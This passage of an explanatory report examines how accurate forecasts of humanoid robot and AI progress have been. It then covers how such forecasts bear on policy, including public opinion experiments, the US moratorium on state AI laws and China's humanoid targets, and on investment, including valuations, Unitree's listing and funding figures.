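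A year later, a humanoid called Lightning, built by the Chinese smartphone maker Honor, won the same event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) compares this with the roughly 57 minutes Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda took in Lisbon the month before. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a person steered it remotely, and the scoring rules favoured robots that steered themselves.

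Lightning ran fast enough to meet the milestone. It averaged about 2 minutes and 23 seconds per kilometre over the 21.1-kilometre half-marathon, or just under 12 minutes for each 5 kilometres. The best human runners need more than twelve and a half minutes for a single 5-kilometre race.

Lightning did not meet the other conditions as clearly. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that it hit a barricade near the end and fell, and people had to help it up. The robots had a lane to themselves, and the fastest man in the race for humans that day took more than 67 minutes, so Lightning beat the best runners' times without racing them. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) adds that the robots' teams had mapped and rehearsed the course, and that support crews followed the robots.

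A strict judge could therefore say that no robot has met the milestone. But ESPAI's respondents were forecasting when the task would be feasible. The 2023 survey defines a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. By that definition, robots have very probably met the milestone, about two years before the 2016 median. That is a good result for a forecast made a decade earlier by people who mostly did not build robots. The forecast looks even more accurate by Asterisk's list, which puts it at 2026 for the race.

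### Why running says little about housework

The same researchers expected robots to master laundry six years before they could outrun people, but robots outran people first. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that people wrongly assume a record half-marathon is harder for a robot than folding laundry.

A robot running on a known road repeats one movement thousands of times and touches almost nothing except the ground, and engineers can train that movement in simulation. Alan Fern, who helped build Cassie, credited the Beijing robots' improvement to engineering and investment and saw no scientific advance in how they moved. Ding thought the main achievement was cooling, because motors overheat when they run hard for an hour. Honor had adapted a liquid cooling system from its phones. Lightning also had large hip and knee motors but small, light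 arms, a design that suits running but would work poorly for cleaning.

Honor's engineers hope to use the cooling system and sturdier structure in industrial robots. This is reasonable, because a robot that works a full shift must not overheat or break. Both changes would let robots work longer, but wouldn't improve what they can do with their hands.

Only 38 percent of the entries ran autonomously, and those followed a known route. Fern compared this to early self-driving cars that could only keep to their lane. He would have been more impressed by a robot that navigated an unfamiliar, crowded market. Jonathan Hurst, who co-created Cassie and co-founded Agility Robotics, says his company has spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid to work safely in a warehouse.

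Rodney Brooks called the race "just a stupid publicity stunt". He argues more broadly that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it can do everything else a person with that ability could do. A person who runs a half-marathon in 50 minutes can also carry a cup of tea across a busy room, but nobody can infer from the race that Lightning can.

### Company promises and a sceptic's scorecard

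Company promises about humanoids are harder to score than benchmark forecasts, because companies often leave unclear whether they mean a demonstration, a sale or unsupervised work. In April 2024, Elon Musk told investors Tesla might be able to sell its Optimus robot outside the company by the end of 2025. In January 2026, he said Tesla would probably be selling it to the public by the end of 2027. If he meant the same event both times, the date moved back two years in 21 months. He hedged both statements, and sales to other companies could come before sales to the public, but 2025 ended without Optimus going on sale.

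Figure and 1X are the other two American companies whose household humanoids have drawn the most attention. Sales dates would be a poor test of their forecasts, because a robot can go on sale before it can do chores unaided. Epoch AI's review suggests that neither company's robot was ready to run a household in early 2026. It does not show how far either company missed a date, because measuring that would require a promise that specified the chore, the home and the amount of human help.

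Most of the executives' current forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived. Musk's new date and Wang Xingxing's forecast of a breakthrough will be among the first that can be checked.

Brooks has published dated predictions about technology since 2018 and scores them every January. Few company leaders do anything similar. But many of his predictions are only that something will not happen before a certain year, so they stay correct for as long as nothing happens. Where progress is slow, someone who understood nothing about robotics could build a good record this way. Brooks still risks being proved wrong in public by a sudden advance. To compare him fairly with an optimist, we would also need to know the year by which he expects each thing to have happened.

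Brooks's newest claim, that today's humanoids will never learn to be truly dexterous, is unresolved. Robots missed the 2016 forecast for laundry, which fits his view but does not confirm it, since they could still succeed later. He runs a robotics company, Robust.AI, so he is not a neutral judge of his competitors.

### Separate track records

AI software has mostly advanced faster than forecast, while the few forecasts about useful manual work that have come due were too optimistic. The evidence on software is far better, since it covers hundreds of forecasters and benchmarks with published scores. The evidence on manual work is limited to laundry, probably LEGO, and one company's sales date. Even robotics should not be treated as a single subject, because researchers underestimated progress with legs, as the race in Beijing showed, and overestimated progress with hands.

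Forecasters have been accurate about some kinds of progress and wrong about others. The AI Digest's respondents came within a point of the correct score on FrontierMath but were off by nearly half on revenue. LEAP's panel greatly underestimated progress in mathematics but correctly expected little effect on employment. The gap in accuracy is probably wider between software and robots, because forecasters can extend a trend in software benchmark scores but have no comparable series for robots doing chores in unfamiliar homes.

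The people forecasting AI are also mostly different from those forecasting humanoid robots. The leaders whose forecasts Todd rates as nearly right run AI laboratories and were describing systems they were about to release. The executives who promise household humanoids depend on motors, hands, factories and safety approval as well as software. Musk runs companies of both kinds, but he has already missed one date for Optimus, and other people's accurate forecasts about chatbots are no reason to trust his next date for the robot.

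## How do these differences affect policy?

Expected arrival dates could influence policy in three ways. Voters who think general AI is close may demand action sooner, legislators may plan around experts' forecasts, and governments may set their own target dates and spend money to meet them. Researchers have causal evidence only about the public, and it suggests that hearing an earlier date hardly changes which policies people support. The evidence about legislators and governments is limited to cases in which forecasts and decisions appeared together.

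### Telling people a date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The texts described machines that could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The control group read no date. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated several policies.

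*Future Shock or Future Shrug* (Menon and Zhang, UC Merced, 2025) reports that earlier dates for AI's arrival generally did not make people more concerned about job loss. They also did not raise support for limiting automation, funding job retraining or introducing a universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen). Taken together, the three groups that read a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of any of the policies.

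UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the group given the 2060 date became significantly more worried. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found this date more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. According to the same press release, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result and the study's abstract.

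Participants barely changed their own estimates of when job losses would occur, so the experiment tests the effect of hearing an early date much better than the effect of believing one. Someone who watches a machine take over a colleague's work might change their mind about both the timing of job losses and policy.

The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 5.6 percentage points. A newer experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which Cornell University's ethics board approved in June 2026, may have the same problem. Its registration lists 1,500 planned participants, with 250 in each main group, which would give a margin of about 9 points.

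### Describing the effects instead

People respond more clearly to claims about what AI will do. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. It randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about automation and AI, or no statement.

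Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Information about harms probably persuades people more than information about dates, but the two studies do not prove this, because Menon and Zhang's smaller experiment could have missed effects of 3 or 4 points.

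The statements had less predictable effects on support for particular policies. People who read the pessimistic statement were more likely to favour a tax on robots than people who read the optimistic one. But all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. Battiston and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies such as an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution.

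Many people who want politicians to act also do little to make them act. Almost 43 percent of Battiston and colleagues' participants said they intended to sign a petition about AI, but only about 3 percent did. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties in Europe and the United States had said so little about automation and AI, since a party gains little from raising a subject that makes voters less active.

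Voters also misjudged how far automation had already gone. Only about 12 percent came within five of the correct number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most guessed too high.

### Agreement on regulation

The public and experts differ greatly on how soon AI will advance and how much good it will do, but they give similar answers about regulation. The table shows McClain and colleagues' findings from Pew's paired 2024 surveys.

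| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned that the US government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | About 60% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Comfortable with the control they have | 38% | 19% |
| Not sure how much control they want | 4% | 26% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
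| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Trust in companies differs more between university and private-sector experts than between experts and the public. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39 percent of those in private business. Among the public, majorities of both Democrats (64 percent) and Republicans (55 percent) worried more about too little regulation than too much.

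This agreement is broad, but it does not show that people want the same policies. Someone who wants a ban on fake videos and someone who wants a licence for every powerful model would both say they fear too little regulation. The question also did not include dates, so people could give the same answer even if their predictions for general AI were decades apart.

### Six policies and what they would cost

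Disagreements are larger on more specific questions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey described six policies and how the government would pay for each, and asked who would support them.

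| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for retraining | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Large government programme to speed up AI | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on the electricity used by large AI operations | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
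| Guaranteed government job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

Every group favoured help for people who lose their jobs. The groups disagreed most about guaranteed jobs, which the public supported four times as often as economists did. The public also preferred guaranteed jobs to a basic income, which fits the global survey behind TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026). The public respondents were paid volunteers, and there were few AI experts and superforecasters, so differences of a few points mean little.

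Economists opposed the job guarantee even though they expected it to raise labor force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work. Their median forecast was a rise of 1 percentage point by 2030, or 2 points if AI progressed rapidly. They thought a basic income would lower participation by 2 points. But they expected no gain in economic growth from the job guarantee, and some dismissed the jobs as make-work. A voter who cares most about having a job and an economist who cares most about output could accept all these forecasts and still vote differently.

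Different expectations about the pace of AI do not seem to explain the disagreement. Karger and colleagues asked for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. About 59 percent of the public gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the median respondent did, compared with 45 percent of the economists and 54 percent of the AI experts. In LEAP, by contrast, the public usually expects slower progress than the experts do, so which group expects faster progress depends on the question and on which experts answer it.

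Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, rather than how soon such AI would arrive, so agreeing on a date would leave most of the disagreement in place. Their calculation covered economic outcomes, not support for policies, but people who disagree about whether AI will destroy jobs have an obvious reason to disagree about a job guarantee.

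Respondents did not expect any of these policies to become law, even the popular ones. More than two-thirds of every group supported retraining, yet the median economist gave it a 10 percent chance of being implemented and the median superforecaster 3.5 percent. The public put the chance higher, at 20 percent.

### A ten-year ban on state AI laws

Forecasts reach people who advise legislators. Karger and colleagues acknowledge comments from participants in a seminar at the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic estimates for Congress. This doesn't show that the forecasts had any influence, and nobody seems to have run an experiment on legislators like the one Menon and Zhang ran on the public.

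The clearest recent case of legislators arguing about AI timelines began in May 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz, argued that differing state rules would hold American companies back in their competition with China.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that a ten-year ban was far too long because AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill without knowing that it contained the ban, later opposed the ban because, she said, nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. People who are unsure when AI will bring such changes can accept her argument without sharing Amodei's early date.

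Opponents also cited polls. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, publicized a YouGov survey in which far more voters opposed the ban than supported it. But voters could oppose it without expecting general AI soon, or ever, because state laws also deal with existing problems such as fake sexual images.

Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed to shorten the ban to five years, but Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The attempted compromise suggests that the length of the ban mattered to senators, but it does not show that they had accepted Amodei's forecast, since many were also defending states' rights, children's safety or musicians whose voices AI can imitate. At most, this case shows that forecasts and polls gave the ban's opponents useful arguments.

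### Targets and rules for humanoid robots

China has set official target dates for humanoids. In November 2023, guidelines from its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called for batch production of humanoids by 2025, and for a secure supply chain and a world-class industry by 2027. In March 2025, China's planning agency announced a state-backed venture fund for robotics, AI and other advanced technologies, which it expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan (roughly $138 billion) over 20 years. But the agency has since warned of a bubble in humanoids.

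The 2025 production target was easier to meet than a target for useful work would have been. Makers produced thousands of humanoids that year, but factories were still only testing them in late 2026. An official target can speed up work that money can buy, such as building factories and motors, without improving the robots' dexterity as much.

The United States had no comparable national target in 2025. In March of that year, Tesla, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and other companies asked Congress for a national robotics strategy, citing China's plans as a reason. In September, the Department of Commerce began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security, a step that can lead to tariffs. Both actions focused more on who would make the robots than on when they would be useful.

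Europe has concentrated on safety. The European Union adopted a new Machinery Regulation in 2023, and most of its rules are due to apply from January 2027. It covers humanoids and other machines, including those whose behaviour changes as they learn. Manufacturers must meet its requirements before selling a robot in the EU, regardless of when humanoids are ready for sale.

Rivalry explains the Chinese and American measures better than public opinion or expert forecasts do. The Chinese guidelines describe humanoids as a new area of technological competition and a possible successor to the computer, the smartphone and the electric car. Hexagon's survey found Chinese adults much more comfortable than British adults with the idea of a robot at home, but Hexagon ran it two years after the guidelines came out. By then, people in China had seen many more robots, so the policy may partly explain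 their comfort.

Expert forecasts don't fit the Chinese dates well either. Most roboticists and analysts who gave dates for robots doing general housework chose dates after 2035. The ministry could accept those forecasts and still want factories and suppliers ready by 2027, because a country that waits until the robots work may find another country already making them. This evidence is about stated motives and the order of events, so it cannot rule out that optimistic advice from robot companies also influenced officials.

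### Rules for robots that do not come

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a legal status for robots under which the most sophisticated autonomous ones might count as "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter the following year, partly because they thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do. The Commission did not adopt the idea, so the mistake had little effect beyond the time and attention spent on it.

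If the proposal had become law, a company whose robot injured someone might have tried to shift the blame to the robot. Early rules can also lock in a poor definition. A law written for two-legged robots would not cover a wheeled machine with the same arms, the same software and the same ability to hurt a child. If compliance is expensive, a rule aimed at a danger that is decades away also protects large companies from smaller competitors in the meantime.

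### No preparation for systems that do

The opposite mistake, preparing too late, would leave workers and regulators to improvise. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study expect labor force participation to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. They attribute roughly half of that decline, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI. A government can pass a spending bill in weeks, but it needs much longer to train inspectors, set up a benefits system or learn which retraining courses work.

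A simple calculation shows when disagreement about dates should matter. Let *p* be the chance that a technology arrives before a government that waits could be ready, *L* the loss that early preparation would avoid, and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparing early is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Forecasts from LEAP's experts imply about a 20 percent chance of general AI by 2039. At that probability, a measure is worth its cost if it would prevent a loss more than five times as large if general AI arrives. A sceptic who puts the chance at 5 percent would require a loss 20 times as large. The experts and the sceptic could easily agree on a cheap measure, such as collecting better data on accidents and layoffs, but disagree about a 15 percent sales tax to fund a basic income.

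The same weighing of probability against harm applies to humanoids, but the stakes are smaller in most cases. A badly designed household robot can injure the people near it, but a regulator can order a recall. Some of the harms people fear from general AI, such as losing control of it, may be irreversible, which is a reason to prepare for general AI even at a lower probability.

### Policies that do not depend on a date

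Governments can tie rules to events rather than dates, which avoids some of the disagreement over when general AI and humanoid robots will arrive. For example, unemployment insurance pays when a worker loses a job, and the EU's machinery rules apply when a robot goes on sale. Such policies still help people hurt by ordinary automation if general AI or useful humanoids come late.

Some evidence supports retraining. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The programme shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised participants' total earnings by more than $18,000. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected a retraining programme to raise labor force participation by 0.5 percentage points by 2030 in general, and by 1 point if AI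 progressed rapidly.

But policies that help whether change is slow or fast may not be enough in both cases. Some of the same economists doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI would take over new tasks. A one-percentage-point rise in labor force participation would also offset only part of the decline that the economists expected AI to cause by 2050. Karger and colleagues note that slow and uneven change may call for targeted help, while rapid and broad automation may require much larger reforms to taxes and redistribution.

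One response is to plan for both. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* argues that governments do not have to choose between retraining and universal basic income, because they suit different stages of a single transition. In the first stage, AI displaces workers in particular occupations, much as past automation did. This approach is sensible as long as the first stage lasts long enough for governments to prepare for the second. If it lasts only two or three years, a government that waits for it to end will start preparing too late.

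Governments cannot easily ignore timing when they set budgets. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider the timing of AI's economic effects highly uncertain, so they work through several long-term scenarios for the federal debt. The scenarios combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, lost jobs and a larger share of income going to owners of capital. A finance ministry could use this method to prepare several responses without relying on one forecast, but it would still have to decide how much to save this year.

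Rules triggered by an event also need an event that people can recognise. The unemployment insurance in Karger and colleagues' survey would cover only workers in industries at high risk of automation, so officials would have to decide which industries those are. A law that took effect when general AI arrived would be even harder to apply, since some researchers think it has already arrived. Lost jobs and injuries are easier to count, but a rule triggered by them would take effect only after people had been hurt. Such a rule would suit a retraining programme better than a safeguard against a system that nobody could switch off.

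## How do these differences affect investment?

Investors bet on arrival dates that nobody can confirm, because those who wait until useful robots arrive will probably have to pay far more for shares. Governments, by contrast, can write rules that take effect only when the robots arrive. Hopes for humanoids have clearly led investors to commit a lot of money since 2024, but there is little evidence that they based their timelines on roboticists' forecasts, and almost none that they based them on public opinion.

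### What a ten-year delay costs

Investors value money less the later it arrives, because they could earn a return on it in the meantime and because something may go wrong while they wait. They express this as a discount rate. At a rate *r*, today's value of a payment that arrives in *n* years is the payment divided by (1 + *r*)ⁿ.

At a discount rate of 15 percent, $100 received at the end of 2030 is worth about $57 at the end of 2026 (100 ÷ 1.15⁴), while $100 received at the end of 2040 is worth about $14 (100 ÷ 1.15¹⁴). Two investors who disagree only about whether the money will arrive in 2030 or 2040 would therefore give the same company values that differ by a factor of about four. At 8 percent, the factor would be about two.

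This understates the cost of delay, because a robot company has to pay its engineers while it waits. If it raised the money by selling a tenth of itself to new investors every year for ten years, an early investor's stake would shrink to about 35 percent of its original size (0.9¹⁰).

However, investing can make sense even if an early date is unlikely. Suppose a $100 stake has a 10 percent chance of being worth $3,000 at the end of 2030 and will otherwise be worth nothing. The average payoff is $300, which is worth about $172 today at the same 15 percent rate, so the stake is a good buy even though it will probably fail. If the payoff came in 2040 instead, the stake would be worth only $42. Venture capitalists, who spread their money over many risky young companies, can agree with a sceptical roboticist about the most likely date and still invest, because they care more about the chance of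 an early success than about the median forecast.

### A wrong forecast about money

State of AI, an annual report on the field, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find products that customers would keep buying. Instead, investment roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that the forecasters had assumed investors would wait for evidence of demand. Investors put money in because foundation models might do for robots what they had done for chatbots. The forecasters may still be right that companies will struggle to find products with lasting demand.

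F-Prime's *State of Robotics H1 2025* (2025) supports the direction of the change but not the exact amounts. F-Prime, a venture capital firm, put funding for "general purpose robotics" at $1.9 billion in 2024 and projected $4.9 billion for 2025, based on data up to August. Its figures include companies that make only software and exclude China. The rise from $2 billion to $5 billion reported by Robotics and Automation News (2025) also comes from F-Prime, so it isn't independent confirmation.

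Funding grew again in 2026, but the available totals cover much more than humanoids. HeadTopics' *ロボット・フィジカルAI企業の資金調達、2026年上半期に334億ドルで2025年通年を上回る* reports that robotics and physical AI companies raised $33.4 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, based on figures from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment. That total includes $5 billion for Anduril, which makes weapons, and $1.75 billion for Saronic, which builds autonomous ships, together a fifth of the money. Prosus Ventures (2026), itself an investor, gives a higher worldwide figure, and City News Service's *Robotic Dreams Get Too Expensive for Investors* gives a figure for China from the research firm iiMedia.

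| Source | What it counts | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI | Humanoids | $1.4 billion (2024) | About $3 billion (2025) |
| F-Prime | Humanoids and general robot software in the US, Europe and Israel | $1.9 billion (2024) | $4.9 billion (2025, projected) |
| PitchBook, in HeadTopics | Robotics and physical AI worldwide | $28.7 billion (2025) | $33.4 billion (first half of 2026) |
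| iiMedia, in City News Service | AI-driven robots in China | Not given | $16.4 billion (first half of 2026) |
| Prosus Ventures | Venture funding for robotics worldwide | Not given | $55 billion (2026, to August) |

None of the 2026 totals can be added to the State of AI series, but they show that investors kept funding robotics, and individual deals show that some of the money went to humanoid makers. Humanoid, a London company, raised $152 million in July at a valuation of $1.35 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026). *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company claims 34,000 pre-orders. That is almost as many humanoids as all makers shipped in the first nine months of the year, by Counterpoint's count, but a pre-order is much weaker evidence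 of demand than a robot a customer paid for and kept.

AgiBot raised several billion yuan in December at a valuation above 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion), according to a source cited in Global Times' *China's robotics startup AgiBot completes new round of funding* (2026). AgiBot had not confirmed the deal.

### What Figure would have to earn

Figure raised about a third of the 2025 total. That September it closed a round of more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. By then it had shipped about 150 robots, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. The stock market valued FANUC, the world's largest maker of industrial robots, at $36 billion, though it had more than a million machines installed and annual revenue of about $5.5 billion.

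Activant Capital calls Figure a "pre-revenue startup", which seems slightly unfair because Figure says it has had robots with a paying customer since December 2024, according to The Robot Report's *2026 State of the Robotics Industry Report* (2026). Still, its revenue from so few robots must be tiny compared with FANUC's.

Activant Capital also points out that Figure's $39 billion valuation exceeds Goldman Sachs's $38 billion forecast for the whole humanoid market in 2035. But this compares the value of all a company's future profits with a single year's sales. A fairer test is how much Figure would have to earn to justify its valuation. If its investors want 15 percent a year for ten years, it must be worth about $158 billion in 2035 (39 × 1.15¹⁰). If shares in a mature manufacturer sell for 20 times yearly profit, Figure would need a profit of about $7.9 billion. At a 20 percent profit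 margin, that requires sales of about $39 billion, slightly more than Goldman expects from all humanoid makers combined.

So Figure's investors must expect a much larger market than Goldman does, much higher margins, or a quick sale to someone more optimistic.

### Market forecasts beside roboticists' dates

Banks and research firms mostly forecast sales, while roboticists forecast abilities. The table puts the two kinds of forecast together.

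| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Daiwa | 112,000 humanoids shipped | 2027 |
| IDC | More than 750,000 shipped | 2030 |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million shipped | 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs | A $38 billion market | 2035 |
| Digitimes | Robots able to take on general housework | After 2035 |
| Adam Jonas, Morgan Stanley | A general-purpose household humanoid | About a decade away |
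| GESDA | Major breakthroughs in robot hardware | About 15 years away |

These forecasts can all be right if robots with limited skills sell well. At $20,000 each, Goldman's market would be 1.9 million robots a year, and factories, warehouses and shops might buy that many before any robot can run a household. But shipments would have to grow very fast. Daiwa, a Japanese bank, cut its forecasts in October 2026 and now expects 54,000 humanoids to ship that year, City News Service reports. Shipments would have to grow by about 90 percent a year from Daiwa's 2027 figure to reach IDC's forecast for 2030, and by 120 percent a year to reach Bank of America's.

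Market estimates are much larger when they include all physical work. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, describes robotics as the technology industry's first chance to enter industries worth $50 trillion. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded a warehouse robot company, attributes the recent funding to the size of this market, though he calls the amounts invested extraordinary.

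The size of an industry is a poor guide to how much employers will spend on robots. Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts five years and replaces a worker who earns $40,000 a year. The employer spends $4,000 a year on the robot, a tenth of the wage. The robot's maker gets none of the remaining $36,000, and competition would probably pass much of it on to customers. Estimating robot spending from industry size also assumes that one general robot can do most kinds of work, that employers will prefer it to cheaper special-purpose machines, and that it will arrive soon enough to matter to today's investors.

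Forecasts of this kind can also change quickly. Goldman raised its estimate sixfold in one year, according to Bessemer Venture Partners' *Bessemer Predicts* (2026). Bessemer, a venture capital firm with stakes in several robotics companies, considers even the new figure conservative. However, it applies the figure to robotics as a whole, while Activant Capital describes it as a forecast for humanoids alone. Jeremy Levine, a Bessemer partner, expects 100,000 times as many robots on Earth within 10 to 20 years. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners. Multiplying that one year's output by 100,000 would give about 400 robots per person.

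### How a promise can help to make itself true

Sociologists such as Harro van Lente and Mads Borup study how expectations about a technology change what people do about it. When a company promises a useful robot by a certain date, investors may fund it, engineers may leave other jobs to join, and suppliers may build parts for a product that does not exist yet. Rivals may make similar promises because they fear being left behind. This effort can bring the robot closer, so a promise that was too optimistic at first may become more realistic. If the robot is late, the same people may feel misled and withdraw, even from work that needed only a few more years.

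The choice of date matters here. A near date attracts more money than a distant one, but it can also disappoint people sooner.

The first half of this account fits humanoids well. Leo Wang, a venture capitalist at Qianchuang Capital, says in NDTV's *China Slows Humanoid Robot IPO Rush As Hype Outruns Reality* that Chinese makers of industrial robots have turned to humanoids. He says some founders attracted dozens of prospective investors within weeks and refused the usual checks on their business. The money may also speed up the research if a lack of data is holding robots back, as many roboticists think, because investors can pay to collect more. Bessemer estimates that the world has roughly 300,000 hours of data on robots handling objects, compared with about a billion hours of internet video, and expects the industry to spend more than $3 billion on collecting data over two years.

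But spending based on expectations can also be mistaken for real demand. Some Chinese robot companies earn much of their revenue from data-collection centres, where people train robots, and from joint ventures in which local governments may provide 80 to 90 percent of the initial money. When a state-backed centre buys a robot for training, the purchase counts as a sale but does not show that anyone wants the robot's work. One unnamed person close to investors estimated that some valuations could fall by 60 to 70 percent without revenue from data-collection centres.

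### Unitree's first months on the stock market

Unitree's share price, which has been public since August 2026, provides the best evidence of how investors' expectations change. The company first sold shares at 150.8 yuan, which valued it at about $9 billion. The shares opened at 1,100 yuan on their first day of trading, fell to 404 yuan by mid-October, and rose to about 657 yuan by 6 November.

*Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (Ma, 2026) reports that a week after the listing, Unitree's shares cost about 877 times the company's yearly profit per share, against an industry average of about 39. The ratio exaggerates how expensive the shares were, because a large one-off payment in shares had reduced the previous year's profit. Unitree earned 386.7 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, the ratio would have been about 460, which still makes sense only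 if profits grow enormously.

These prices are a poor record of when investors expected useful robots, because too much else was happening. Between August and the autumn, Wang Xingxing brought his forecast of a breakthrough forward from a decade to one or two years, yet shares in his company, Unitree, fell to less than half their opening price. The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector* reports that an index of Shanghai technology companies had dropped 40 percent since July. It attributes part of Unitree's recovery to a better rating from the bank JPMorgan and a video of a new robot performing combat moves, neither of which is much evidence of when a robot will do useful work.

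Unitree's shares fell by as much as 6.8 percent on 1 December after China announced that exporters of legged robots would need licences, according to *Unitree Aktie* (2026). Unitree had earned almost 44 percent of its 2025 revenue abroad, so investors had good reason to sell even if they hadn't changed their minds about the technology.

### Disappointment, now and in self-driving cars

Some funding has become harder to get. *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree's volatile debut* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that regulators have informally told banks they will consider a humanoid company's listing only if it shows recurring revenue and either shrinking losses or real innovation. One person told Reuters that listings had effectively stopped, while another described a slowdown without a formal ban. In October, shareholders in some private companies were offering their shares at 65 to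 80 percent of the last valuation, but these were asking prices, and nobody knows how many sold.

Dobot, which makes robot arms, announced a humanoid in March 2025, and its shares rose to about 4.5 times their original price. By November 2026 they had dropped 80 percent, to below the original price. Shares in Geekplus, a maker of warehouse robots that also introduced a humanoid, fell 81 percent from their January peak, even though its new orders grew by more than a third in the first half of the year. An investor can therefore be right that a robot company will grow and still lose money by paying too much for its shares.

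The evidence so far only partly supports the second half of the sociologists' account. Investors have become choosier, but AgiBot's December round suggests they will still pay a high price for a leading company. The slump in shares also coincided with a wider fall in technology stocks, so impatience with robots cannot explain all of it.

Self-driving cars are a more complete example. Venture funding for robotics, including self-driving vehicles, in the United States, Europe and Israel fell 55 percent, from $18.9 billion in 2021 to $8.5 billion in 2023, according to F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026). During that slump, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, while Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, continued. By the end of 2025, Waymo was running commercial driverless taxi services in five American metropolitan areas, and robotics funding had reached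 a record $20.4 billion.

Higher interest rates also reduced venture funding in these years, so disappointment does not explain the whole fall. The technology arrived later than its promoters had said, and a company with a rich and patient owner benefited. Investors in companies that ran out of money got nothing, even though they were right that the technology would arrive. Humanoids could follow a similar course.

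Disappointed investors may also come back, as SoftBank did. The Japanese company bought the robot maker Aldebaran in 2012 and later owned Boston Dynamics for four years before selling it. In 2025 it agreed to pay $5.375 billion for the robotics division of ABB, a Swiss engineering group.

### Is there a bubble?

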